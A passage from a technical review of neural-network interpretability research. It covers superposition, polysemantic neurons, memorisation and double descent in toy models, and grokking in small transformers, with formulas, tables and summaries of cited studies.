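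The proof assumes that the network uses all of its space. The experiments support this assumption, but nobody has derived it from the training process. The sparsest runs fell slightly short of the full total. Several shapes can be evenly spread, so the theorem does not predict which one a network will form.

### Sharing out the capacity

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) defines a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it receives. Shi and colleagues show that the formula for capacity is algebraically the same as the one for feature dimensionality. The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions, so training has to divide a fixed total among the features.

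In the best division, a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature with a fractional share of a dimension. If it would reduce the loss more for feature A than for feature B, the network would do better by moving some capacity from B to A. A feature gets a whole dimension if it is so important that its gain from extra capacity is still higher than this common level when it has one, and gets no capacity if it is so unimportant that its gain is lower even when it has none. Features therefore share dimensions only if extra capacity brings diminishing returns. If returns increase instead, each feature gets a whole dimension or none.

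Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, Σvᵢxᵢ², with fewer neurons than features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of its inputs, and vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The result depends on the features' kurtosis, k, which is the average fourth power of a feature's value when the feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A distribution that is usually zero but occasionally takes large values has a high kurtosis. If k is 3 or less, the network never shares dimensions. If k is greater than 3, the outcome depends on λ, the gain from extra capacity at the point where the budget runs out:

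- features with vᵢ > λ get a whole dimension
- features with vᵢ < 2λ/(k − 1) get nothing
- features in between share

If a feature is active with probability p and uniformly distributed around zero when active, its kurtosis k is 9/(5p). Such features can share dimensions when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.1, the kurtosis is 18, and features with an importance between about 0.12λ and λ share dimensions.

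This network arranged all its shared features in one large group, whereas the Anthropic network formed many small ones. The difference affects decoding, because researchers can choose axes that each mix only a few features, such as the two in an antipodal pair, when the groups are small, but every choice of axes mixes many features when there is one large group. The amount of sparsity alone does not determine the arrangement, because the two networks performed different tasks.

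### Larger networks

Guo and colleagues trained Anthropic's model on 10,000 equally frequent and equally important features, with an average of 50 active at a time. In the narrower networks, the features split into a group with directions of substantial length and a group whose directions had almost no length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. This contradicted earlier theories of large networks, which had assumed that every feature would get a direction. As the researchers widened the networks, the second group shrank and eventually disappeared.

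They estimate that the network needs a width proportional to E log(n/E) to give every feature a direction, where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. The total number of features matters much less than the number active together. If E is fixed at 50, the formula implies that increasing n from 10,000 to a million would less than double the required width. Below this width, the loss comes mostly from the ignored features and falls slowly as the network widens. Well above it, the loss comes from interference and is roughly inversely proportional to the width.

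A network with a low average loss can still fail on particular inputs. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that represents the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour by three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink (1, 2/3, 2/3) then produce the same two hidden numbers, because equal amounts of all three colours cancel out. No later calculation can distinguish them. The problem disappears if at most two of the three colours are ever present.

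Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved results about how many features can be active before such failures occur. They simplified the problem by making every feature either 0 or 1 and asking only whether the network correctly identifies which ones are active. If the directions are well spread out in d dimensions, the network almost always succeeds on random inputs with up to roughly d/log n active features. If the directions are spread as evenly as possible, the network is guaranteed to succeed on every combination of up to about √d active features, which is only 100 when d is 10,000.

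Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner proved limits on how much a network can gain from superposition. They replaced the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube, because it is easier to analyse. A network that gives each feature its own dimension can reduce the loss by an amount proportional to pd. With the cube and very sparse features, superposition raises this reduction to one proportional to pd³, provided there are enough features. The benefit can therefore grow much faster than the number of dimensions, though the exact rate need not hold for the ReLU.

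### When neurons matter

In the network described so far, rotating all the directions in the hidden space together leaves WᵀW unchanged, and so every output stays the same. The m hidden numbers are just coordinates, and there is no reason to expect any one of them to correspond to a feature. A layer has a privileged basis if something in its design makes the individual coordinates special. Applying a ReLU to each hidden number does this, because a rotation would change which numbers are negative and so are set to zero.

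A rotation can also make neurons polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features at right angles, each lined up with one neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the network still has only two features in two dimensions, and they don't interfere with each other. Polysemantic neurons alone therefore don't show that a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

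Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. These networks were hard to train well, so for each level of sparsity the team trained 1,000 and kept the one with the lowest loss. When features were common in the data, each neuron represented a single feature. As features became sparser, some neurons came to represent several features while others still represented one, and eventually all were polysemantic.

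The paper acknowledges a weakness in the experiment. The network only has to copy its input, and the hidden ReLU makes this harder. If the hidden layer has a bias, training raises all the activations above zero, where the ReLU has no effect.

### Computing in superposition

A better test needs a task for which the hidden ReLU is useful. Elhage and colleagues chose the absolute value, which removes a number's minus sign. Two neurons can compute it, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The researchers let the features range from −1 to 1 and allowed the network to learn separate weights for reading and writing. With three features and six neurons, it learned this method, using two neurons for each feature.

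"Toy Models of Superposition" also describes networks trained to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Computing each absolute value separately takes two neurons, so 40 neurons could handle 20 features this way. Each neuron worked on one feature when features were common, but on several when features were sparse. With sparse features, the network computed approximate absolute values for more features than it could have handled separately, so it was calculating with features in superposition as well as storing them.

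At intermediate levels of sparsity, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from its main feature, and its weaker ones come from a mixture. These neurons resemble the ones with one main function that Cammarata describes in language models. In the toy network, the weaker responses help compute the other features, but the removal test by Tigges and colleagues suggests that such responses contribute little in at least one language model.

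Elhage and colleagues also traced how neurons in one network worked together. One type of neuron receives two features with unequal weights, for example 2 and −1/2, and passes its activation to the two outputs with weights of 1/2 and 2. If the first feature is 1 and the second is 0, the activation is 2, so the neuron adds 1 to the first output, which is correct, and 4 to the second, which should be 0. If the first feature is 0 and the second is −1, the activation is 1/2, so the neuron adds 1 to the second output, which is correct, and only 1/4 to the first. The unequal weights therefore make the error in the first output smaller and the error in the second larger. Another neuron corrects the second output by subtracting a large amount from it whenever the first feature is positive. This makes the total negative, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

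Computing new features takes more neurons than storing existing ones. Shi and colleagues review a 2024 result by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit about features that are either on or off. A layer with m neurons can store a number of sparse features that grows exponentially with m. But a network design with fixed depth and precision that must work for any list of combinations such as "A and B" can only handle lists of up to about m²/log m combinations. A network built for one particular list may be able to compute more.

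Other effects can also easily look like computation in superposition. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and dropped the rest, which suggested that it was computing in superposition. But according to the survey, Bhagat and colleagues showed in 2026 that the design had unintentionally mixed a little of each feature into the targets for the others. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

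Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the clean task. With the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it handled all 100. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. Replacing one feature's activation pattern with another's changed the output accordingly, which is good evidence that the network used these shared codes. So whether a network computes in superposition can depend on how training measures error, even when the features and the number of neurons stay the same.

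### From the toy to real networks

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear which of their results would generalise to real networks. They expected superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to generalise, but were much less sure about the geometry. They also found that networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small, deliberately harmful changes to the input as superposition formed, because interference lets an attacker alter the reading of one feature by changing others. They were also cautious about applying this finding to real networks, where such vulnerability has other good explanations.

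The main difficulty is that the experiments assume much of what researchers would like to know about a real network. The inputs come as a list of separate features, most of the experiments make those features independent, and the researchers set how sparse they are. The results show that training produces superposition under these conditions, but not that InceptionV1 or a language model meets them. For example, if neuron 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars because it detects a V shape, it represents one feature rather than two unrelated ones. The toy model also represents every feature as a single direction, which real networks may not always do.

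Larger models provide some indirect evidence. A 2025 theory by Liu and colleagues predicts that, under strong superposition, the loss is inversely proportional to a model's width. In openly available language models, they found that the loss is inversely proportional to the width raised to the power of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted power of 1. Shi and colleagues caution that a similar exponent does not show that interference is the cause. Predicting how the loss changes with the frequency of the features, and then testing that prediction, would be more convincing.

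In their 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues also predicted less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, such as the one that Tigges and colleagues tested. Extra neurons add little computation in these models, so there is less to gain from having features share neurons. The Gemma 3 models, which use all their neurons for every token, did need a larger share of them in the removal test, as the prediction implies. But the models also differ in size, training data and design, so a proper test would compare two models that differ only in their use of experts.

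## Toy networks with spare neurons and with few examples

Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks that had more features than dimensions, and they generated new examples throughout training. Later researchers changed each of these conditions. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) gave a network more neurons than features, and some of its neurons still became polysemantic. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained a network on a small, fixed set of examples, and it stored the examples themselves in superposition.

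### How a feature settles on one neuron

Lecomte and colleagues set out the mathematics in a preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*. Their network has n features and m neurons, where m ≥ n. Feature i has a list of m weights, Wᵢ, one for each neuron, and the network uses the same weights to read the features back out. There are only n training examples, each with one feature set to 1 and the others to 0. When feature i is on, the network's output for feature j is ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ).

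The readings are all correct if every list has length 1 and no two lists have a positive dot product. Giving each feature its own neuron meets these conditions. The conditions can also hold when two features share a neuron as an antipodal pair, with weights of 1 and −1, even though this network has enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

The loss includes a penalty on activations, with a strength of λ:

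L = Σᵢ [(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁]

The first term pushes each list towards length 1, and the second reduces false readings. In the third, ‖Wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is smaller when a feature uses fewer neurons. For example, the lists (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) both have length 1, but their sums are 1.4 and 1.

Suppose we ignore interference for a moment. Apart from constant factors, a positive weight w in feature i's list then changes at the rate

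(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)w − λ

The growth is proportional to the weight, but the shrinkage is the same for every weight. If λ is 0.01 and 1 − ‖Wᵢ‖² is 0.1, a weight of 0.15 grows at a rate of 0.005, and a weight of 0.05 shrinks at the same rate. Weights above the threshold λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²), here 0.1, grow, and those below it shrink. The threshold rises as small weights disappear, because the surviving weights bring the list closer to length 1. Weights that were once well above the threshold fall below it, until only one is left. This takes time roughly proportional to 1/λ.

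The neuron that ends up representing a feature is usually the one that had the largest weight for it at the start of training. Since the starting weights are random, the same neuron can easily end up representing two unrelated features.

### Counting the collisions

The outcome depends on the signs of the two weights. If they have the same sign, each feature produces a false reading of the other, and training shrinks both weights until the neuron no longer represents at least one of the features. If the signs are opposite, there is no false reading, so the neuron ends up representing both features. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity.

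The expected number of collisions follows from the same reasoning as the birthday problem. In a group of 23 people there are 253 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 365 chance of sharing a birthday, so we should expect about 0.7 shared birthdays. With features in place of people and neurons in place of days, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each has a 1/m chance of starting with the same favourite neuron. Half of these collisions have opposite signs:

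expected polysemantic neurons ≈ n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/4m

The researchers tested this with 256 features, which make 32,640 pairs, and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The formula gives these predictions:

| Neurons | Expected collisions | Expected polysemantic neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 127.5 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 31.9 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 8.0 | 4 |

In the trained networks, the number of polysemantic neurons varied in proportion to n²/m, and the constant of 1/4 was fairly accurate. The estimate is least accurate when neurons are scarce, because it counts three features on one neuron as three separate collisions.

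Adding neurons is therefore an inefficient way to reduce polysemanticity. A network with 10,000 features would need about 25 million neurons to bring the expected number of polysemantic ones down to one. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes, but does not test, a method that would need fewer neurons. The method is to copy a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and resume training, in the hope that each copy will keep one of the features.

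The main weakness of the experiment is that no training example contains two features at once, so sharing a neuron has no disadvantage. One reader of the preliminary report predicted that polysemantic neurons would become much rarer, and perhaps vanish, if features often occurred together. The researchers replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together, but they agreed that the effect was worth measuring. Features that did occur together would probably have to separate early in training, because once a feature has only one neuron left, the penalty pushes any small weight on a spare neuron back to zero. Such a weight increases the penalty in proportion to its size but changes the readings only in proportion to its square.

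Few real networks use this penalty, but the 2024 paper reports that noise in the neurons can also produce incidental polysemanticity. Nobody yet knows how much of the polysemanticity in real networks is incidental, or whether one could tell from the trained network alone.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one explanation for it. The rotation mentioned in the previous section produces the first without the second. In a layer without a ReLU, two neurons might represent two features, x₁ and x₂, as follows:

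h₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

h₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

Both neurons respond to both features, but (h₁ + h₂)/√2 equals x₁ and (h₁ − h₂)/√2 equals x₂, even when both features are active.

Colliding features fall between rotation and superposition. They have opposite directions, so no choice of axes separates them, and the network would misread them if both were active. But the network has enough dimensions to keep them apart. They are not in superposition if the term means representing more features than there are dimensions. Shi and colleagues instead require that the features' directions overlap and that a decoder can still recover each feature. Colliding features meet both conditions, although the survey's formal model also assumes fewer dimensions than features.

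The distinction matters in practice because each arrangement calls for a different remedy.

| Arrangement | Example | Do directions overlap? | What could separate the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 2 features, 2 neurons | No | A different choice of axes |
| Collision | 256 features, 1,024 neurons | In some pairs | Splitting the neuron and retraining |
| Superposition | 5 features, 2 dimensions | Yes | More dimensions, or a decoder that exploits sparsity |

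A neuron can also look polysemantic when no feature has a direction of its own. Ten neurons that are either on or off have 1,024 patterns, so each of 1,024 items can have a different one. Each neuron is then on for half of the items, which may have nothing in common.

Polysemanticity and superposition can even move in opposite directions. Dropout is a training method that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step. Marshall and Kirchner found in 2024 that it makes neurons more polysemantic, because a feature has to be spread over several neurons to survive. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates how many features such networks represent. The method trains a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculates each feature's share, pᵢ, of the total activation. The effective number of features is

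F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four equally active features give F = 4, and features that are rarely active add little. In small networks trained on three logical tasks at once, dropout reduced F by up to half, probably because storing each feature several times leaves room for fewer features. F fell the most in the narrower networks, as this explanation would predict.

### Storing examples instead of features

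Henighan and colleagues returned to a network with far too few dimensions, but limited its training data to learn how networks memorise. A language model that can recite a passage might have a dedicated neuron that detects it, but a model that memorised many passages this way would soon run out of neurons. Superposition would require far fewer neurons, since the model never has to detect two different passages at the same point in a text.

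Their network had the same design as the original toy model. It had 10,000 equally important features and, in the main experiments, two hidden dimensions. Each feature was zero with probability 0.999, so about ten were active in a typical example. The researchers scaled every example to length 1 and trained each network on a fixed set of T examples, using the whole set for each of 50,000 updates.

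With a small T, the features' directions formed a confusing scatter. But when plotted by their hidden numbers, the training examples lay at the corners of a regular polygon with T sides. The network was treating each example as a single feature. Each example had what the paper calls a dimensionality of 2/T, as each of T features would if they shared two dimensions evenly.

This works because two examples rarely share an active feature. When each has ten active features out of 10,000, the chance that they share one is about 1%. The examples therefore behave like the one-feature inputs in Lecomte's experiment, where no two features occur together.

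To rebuild a stored example, the network has to distinguish it from its neighbours on the polygon. If the corners are at distance r from the centre, an example's dot product with itself is r², and its dot product with each neighbour is r²cos(360°/T), where T is the number of examples. A negative bias that cancels the neighbours' dot products lowers the example's own by the same amount. For the remainder to equal 1, r² must be 1/(1 − cos(360°/T)), which makes r about 1.2 for five examples, 2.3 for ten and 6.8 for thirty. A network with unlimited numerical precision could store any number of perpendicular examples, but its weights would have to keep growing, and weight decay penalises large weights. In the trained networks, the hidden vectors were longest at about 30 examples and shrank rapidly in larger datasets.

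With many thousands of training examples, the examples no longer had their own positions. Instead, five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon, and the network largely left out the other 9,995. Between these two regimes, the researchers found no clean arrangement of either features or examples.

### The peak in the test loss

The test loss was highest at intermediate dataset sizes, so adding data made performance on unseen examples worse before making it better. This is a form of double descent, in which the test loss falls, rises and then falls again as the dataset or the network grows. The researchers averaged over four random datasets at each size to check that the peak was not due to chance. They also found double descent when they varied the number of hidden dimensions. In networks with four hidden dimensions, longer training made the peak larger, and strong weight decay removed it.

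Fitting a straight line shows how such a peak can arise. Two points are just enough to determine a line, but if they lie close together, a small error in either one makes the slope badly wrong. Additional points make the slope less sensitive to such errors. Prompted by Henighan's results, Rylan Schaeffer, a co-author of Lecomte's paper, analyzed double descent in linear regression geometrically. He places the peak near the point where a model has just enough parameters to fit its training examples. According to Schaeffer, the peak can occur without random noise in the data, as long as even the best possible model of that kind makes errors. The toy network meets this condition because two numbers cannot hold 10,000 features.

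The peak in the original experiment is small. The test loss in the intermediate range was about 1.01, while a network that always outputs zeros has a loss of 1 because every example has length 1. The networks that learned features did only slightly better than 1, since five features out of 10,000 account for about 0.05% of the total. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher whose replication appears with the paper, found the same three regimes but test losses as high as 5,000. His networks needed 20,000 examples before they learned features, compared with 5,000 in the original. Neither he nor the original team could explain the differences.

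Jermyn also tested two explanations of when networks start to learn features. The one that fitted better is that a network has to see a feature several times, in different combinations, to distinguish it from the features around it. Across networks trained on data of very different sparsity, feature learning began when each feature had appeared about ten times, although the pattern was less clear with more hidden dimensions. The other explanation is that networks start to learn features when the weight decay penalty for storing more examples becomes too large. Stronger weight decay should then make feature learning begin earlier, but it had no apparent effect.

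Marius Hobbhahn's *More Findings on Memorization and Double Descent* gives some support to this explanation. When he used only 1,000 features and made them ten times as frequent, the peak came at a dataset one-tenth the size. He also found double descent in a network with a hidden ReLU layer and in one trained with cross-entropy. In the simplest cases he could read the memorised examples directly from the weights, but he could not do this for slightly more complicated networks.

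### Memorised examples among the features

A network can also store both features and examples. Jermyn trained one on 30,000 examples in which a single example appeared five times. The repeated example occupied one corner of the pentagon, and four features occupied the others. When more than five examples were repeated, five of them filled the pentagon and the network learned no features.

A rough calculation shows why so few repeats are enough. A feature appears in T(1 − S) examples, where S is the probability that it is zero, so learning it reduces the error in that many places. An example contains n(1 − S) active features, so memorising one that appears R times reduces the error in Rn(1 − S) places. Memorising therefore uses a dimension better when R exceeds roughly T/n. The boundary was at about 0.4T/n in Jermyn's larger datasets and above T/n in the smaller ones.

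If a real network did this across a layer of neurons, a neuron could respond both to a genuine feature and to a few unrelated memorised examples, which would look like an arbitrary mixture to someone inspecting the neuron. This is a possible link between polysemanticity and memorising, but Henighan's two hidden dimensions had no ReLU of their own, so the experiment is not direct evidence about individual neurons.

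Chris Olah, another of the paper's authors, looked for memorised examples in a slightly more realistic network, which had 512 hidden neurons and classified handwritten digits. For each training image, he searched for the direction in which its activations stood out most from those of the other images. The image's score was its share of the total squared activation in that direction. A few images scored almost 100 times higher than typical ones, and they tended to be strangely drawn digits. Hobbhahn replicated the result, but he warns in his follow-up, *More Findings on Maximal Data Dimension*, that the score is tricky to use. A strange digit might also produce unusual activations in a network that had never seen it. Comparing training images with equally strange unseen ones would show how much of the score comes from memorising.

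### Dataset size and training time

The change from storing examples to learning features resembles grokking, but grokking happens within a single network as it keeps training on the same data. Henighan and colleagues compared different networks, each trained to the end on a dataset of a different size. The toy experiment doesn't show that a network that has stored 100 examples would learn features if it trained for longer. Jermyn even saw the reverse in some networks with intermediate-sized datasets, which briefly learned features but had lost them by the end of training.

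The terms are not always used so strictly. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much random data language models could store and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. When they trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised until the dataset exceeded this capacity, then began to rely on general patterns. The paper calls this change "grokking", although it occurs as the dataset gets larger. Its results point to storage capacity as the cause, whereas Jermyn's point to the number of times each feature appears. The two settings are too different to decide between these explanations.

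Dataset size and training time are nevertheless connected. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that the time a network takes to memorise its training set depends mainly on f, the fraction of its capacity that the data would fill. The measurements fit a simple curve:

epochs to memorise ≈ 12 × exp(11.1f)

This gives about 37 epochs when the data would fill a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 when they would fill half. A larger dataset therefore leaves more time for a general rule to develop before the network finishes memorising. The curve is fitted to measurements with f up to about 0.5 and is not derived from a theory.

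*Superposition as Lossy Compression* tests the connection between superposition and grokking more directly, by tracking the effective number of features, F, in a small network learning addition modulo 53. F dropped sharply at about epoch 60, just as the network began to generalise. Such a drop would be expected if the network had first stored many separate answers in superposition and then replaced them with a compact rule. F alone cannot confirm this explanation, because it measures only how many features there are. Researchers would have to examine what each feature responded to before and after the drop to determine whether the ones that disappeared were stored answers.

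## Networks that generalised long after memorising

The network that learned addition modulo 53 is a later variant of an OpenAI experiment. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported that a small transformer could fit its training examples, do no better than guessing on unseen examples for a very long time, and then learn to answer almost all of them correctly. They called this grokking, after Robert Heinlein's invented word for deep understanding. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), the researchers discovered it when they accidentally trained networks for much longer than usual.

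### Tables of abstract symbols

Each task was to fill in the missing entries of a table, like the one for addition modulo 5 shown earlier. The operations included addition, subtraction, division and several polynomials, all modulo 97, and the composition of permutations of five objects. The addition table has 9,409 entries, and the permutation table has 14,400, because five objects can be ordered in 120 ways.

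As in the earlier examples, the network received each number or permutation as an unrelated label, with nothing to show which object a permutation moves where. This makes some familiar operations equivalent. Modulo 5, the nonzero numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³. Multiplying them means adding the exponents modulo 4, so the task is addition modulo 4 with the symbols renamed. Likewise, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 97 is the same task as adding modulo 96. Division corresponds to subtraction, and the two needed about the same amount of data in the experiments.

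The transformer had two layers and about 400,000 parameters, not counting the embeddings. For each run, Power and colleagues trained the network on a random fraction of the table and tested it on the rest. They usually trained it for 100,000 steps.

The best-known result comes from a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy reached nearly 100% in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy hardly improved until about step 100,000, and it approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. The test loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, then began to fall.

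The researchers chose this extreme case to show how late generalisation can begin, allowing ten times the usual number of steps and using no weight decay. They found that long delays were typical only when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise in the time allowed. With more data, training and test accuracy rose closer together.

### Less data, more time

Power and colleagues measured the effect of the amount of training data most closely for permutations. When the training set was between 25% and 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%, which compounds to a five- to eightfold increase over the whole range. The time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to fall as the set shrank, which further lengthened the delay between memorising and generalising.

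*Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) describes this as a divergence, in which the time to generalise grows without limit as the training set shrinks towards a critical size, the least data that can determine a suitable representation of the symbols. Well above that size, the amount of data has a much milder effect. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, using between 30% and 97% of the data. The time to generalise was roughly proportional to the training fraction raised to the power of −2.04, so doubling the data cut it about fourfold. By that formula, reducing the fraction from 30% to 25% would increase the time by only 45%. The tasks and networks differ, but a power law fitted over such a wide range would also probably miss a steep rise near the critical size.

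Weight decay, which shrinks the weights towards zero, had the largest effect of the training methods that Power and colleagues compared. On permutations, it more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most of the alternatives. Shrinking the weights towards their starting values also helped, but less. The network generalised only when the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was within a range spanning a factor of about ten.

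The operation mattered too. The network tended to need less data for operations that give the same answer when the inputs swap places, such as x² + y², than for similar ones that do not. On some operations it never generalised within the allotted steps, though longer training might have changed the result. With x³ + xy² + y, it only memorised, even when it trained on 95% of the table. It did generalise on one untidy operation, which divides x by y when y is odd and subtracts y from x when y is even.

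The network could also still memorise when it generalised. Power and colleagues replaced the answers to as many as 1,000 training equations with wrong ones taken at random from other equations. The network still reached 100% accuracy on the training data, including the wrong answers, and the errors had little effect on how much data it needed to generalise.

### A circle in the weights

To see what the network had learned, Power and colleagues looked at the output layer, which has a list of weights for each symbol. They plotted each list as a point in a plane using t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar lists close together. For modular addition, they drew a line from each number to the number 8 greater, and the lines showed that the numbers were arranged in a circle, even though nothing in the input indicated that they had an order. For permutations, the points formed clusters that matched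 known subdivisions of the set of permutations. The structure was clearer in networks trained with weight decay.

Such a picture is good evidence that the network has recovered some of the task's structure, but because t-SNE distorts distances, it is weak evidence of how the network computes an answer. Nanda and colleagues later worked out the algorithm in a similar network, as the next section describes.

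### A definition with two times

The original paper defined grokking by example. Amir (2026), in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, gives a formal definition based on two times, for a small ε and δ:

t_mem = the first time at which the training loss is at most ε

t_grok = the first time from t_mem onwards at which test accuracy is at least 1 − δ

A network groks if t_grok is finite and substantially later than t_mem. The definition does not require a particular cause or a rapid rise in test accuracy, and it does not specify how long a delay counts as substantial. Kataria counts a network as having grokked once its test accuracy exceeds 95%, and the delays in that study range from 100 steps to more than 100,000.

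Grokking is striking for its delay and its abruptness, but one can occur without the other. Power and colleagues plotted their division run on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase in steps takes up the same width. The table uses the approximate times given above to compare such an axis, running from 1 to 1,000,000, with an ordinary one.

| Stage | Steps | Share of logarithmic axis | Share of ordinary axis |
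|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy rises | 1 to 1,000 | 50% | 0.1% |
| Test accuracy stays low | 1,000 to 100,000 | 33% | 9.9% |
| Test accuracy rises | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 17% | 90% |

The rise took about nine times as many steps as the wait before it. The delay in this run is real, but much of the rise's apparent suddenness comes from plotting the steps on a logarithmic axis.

In *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (2024), Miller, Gleeson and colleagues proposed measuring delay and sharpness separately. They fitted the same kind of S-shaped curve to training and test accuracy, then calculated the delay from the two curves' midpoints and the sharpness from their steepest slopes. In both a simple linear model and a network that had to ignore irrelevant random digits, longer delays came with more gradual rises in test accuracy. Amir shows that this doesn't always hold by constructing a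 family of training runs in which the delay grows without limit while the rise takes less and less time.

### Accuracy hides gradual change

Accuracy can also make a gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose a test example has two possible answers, and the logit of the right one starts 3 below the other and gains 1 every 1,000 steps. Over 4,000 steps, the probability of the right answer rises from 5% to 12%, 27%, 50% and then 73%, and the loss falls steadily from 3.05 to 0.31. Accuracy on the example stays at zero until step 3,000 and then jumps to one. If most test examples become correct at about the same time, overall accuracy rises steeply. In Amir's constructed runs, accuracy goes from zero to one while the underlying error hardly changes.

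The way accuracy is measured can also produce a delay. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) analyses a linear model in which an answer counts as correct if its squared error is below a threshold. Suppose both losses fall tenfold every 1,000 steps, but the test loss is always 100 times the training loss. Test accuracy then rises 2,000 steps after training accuracy, even though the model improves at a constant rate and never switches from one method to another. In the paper's linear model, the delay is longest when there are about as many training examples as input dimensions.

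For this reason, *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) distinguishes grokking in accuracy from grokking in loss, where the test loss falls only after a delay. The original division run shows both. Its test loss climbed for tens of thousands of steps before falling, so the delay isn't merely a threshold effect.

### Twelve thousand parameters and hundreds of seeds

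Most early reports relied on a few runs. Each run depends on a seed, a number that fixes random choices such as which examples go into the training set. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) therefore measured how often a network grokked across many seeds. The network was a transformer with 11,856 parameters, already trained on a small amount of web text. The tasks were sums and products modulo numbers up to 10.

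Ootani counted a run as a success if its best test accuracy reached 70%. For addition modulo 10, the test loss stayed at the level of guessing for a few hundred epochs and then fell sharply, so the change was abrupt in loss as well as accuracy. But training accuracy was only briefly ahead of test accuracy. These runs improved abruptly, as in grokking, but without much of the delay, and many of them might not count as grokking under Amir's definition.

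Success depended heavily on how much data the network trained on. On the task (ab + cd) mod 10, it succeeded in none of 5 runs when it trained on 10% of the possible inputs, 3 of 5 at 20% and all 5 at 40%. At about 8%, it failed with all 10 seeds, which could have been mistaken for proof that the network was too small for the task.

Whether a network grokked also depended on rounding. Computers round each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Ootani trained 300 seeds twice, with one and with four processor threads, which changes only the order of addition. The number of successes rose only from 74 to 81, but 49 seeds had a different outcome. One went from 25% test accuracy to 100%. Switching from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor changed the outcome of 19 seeds out of 100, again with almost no effect on the total. A single run near the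 boundary is therefore weak evidence of whether a setting causes grokking. Based on single-seed observations, Ootani had at first believed that graphics processors suppress it.

A follow-up, *Small Enough to Know Everything* (Ootani, 2026), trained networks of three sizes from random weights for up to 15,000 epochs, about ten times as long. It required test accuracy to stay at 70% or more for two checks in a row. The table gives the success rates for addition in both studies.

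| Weight decay | First study, 12,000 parameters | Follow-up, 12,000 | Follow-up, 1 million | Follow-up, 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | – | – | – |
| 0.01 | 27% | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| 0.3 | – | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| 1.0 | 0% | – | – | – |

In the first study, success rose with weight decay and then collapsed. Ootani no longer regards this pattern as a property of the task, because the follow-up found no decline. However, the follow-up tested weight decay only up to 0.3, so it did not test what happens at 1.0. The starting weights and the training time both changed between the studies, and either could explain the higher success rates at 0.01.

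The follow-up treats a run that has not grokked when training ends as unfinished, because it might grok with more training. For example, in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, Opus and Lu (2026) trained 16 seeds on addition modulo 113 at each of three training fractions, for up to 40,000 epochs. None grokked at 25%, 11 did at 30%, and all 16 did at 40%. None of the 11 met the grokking criterion before epoch 31,000, so the other five may have needed more epochs. Each fraction also had only one random choice of training examples, which could account for part of the difference between fractions.

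Some training sets make full generalisation impossible. Ootani left whole rows out of the addition table, so the network never saw certain numbers in one of the two positions. With one, two or three rows missing, the best achievable test accuracy was 71%, 43% or 14% respectively. Across 144 runs, no network of any size had a final accuracy significantly above its limit.

### Depth, architecture and activation

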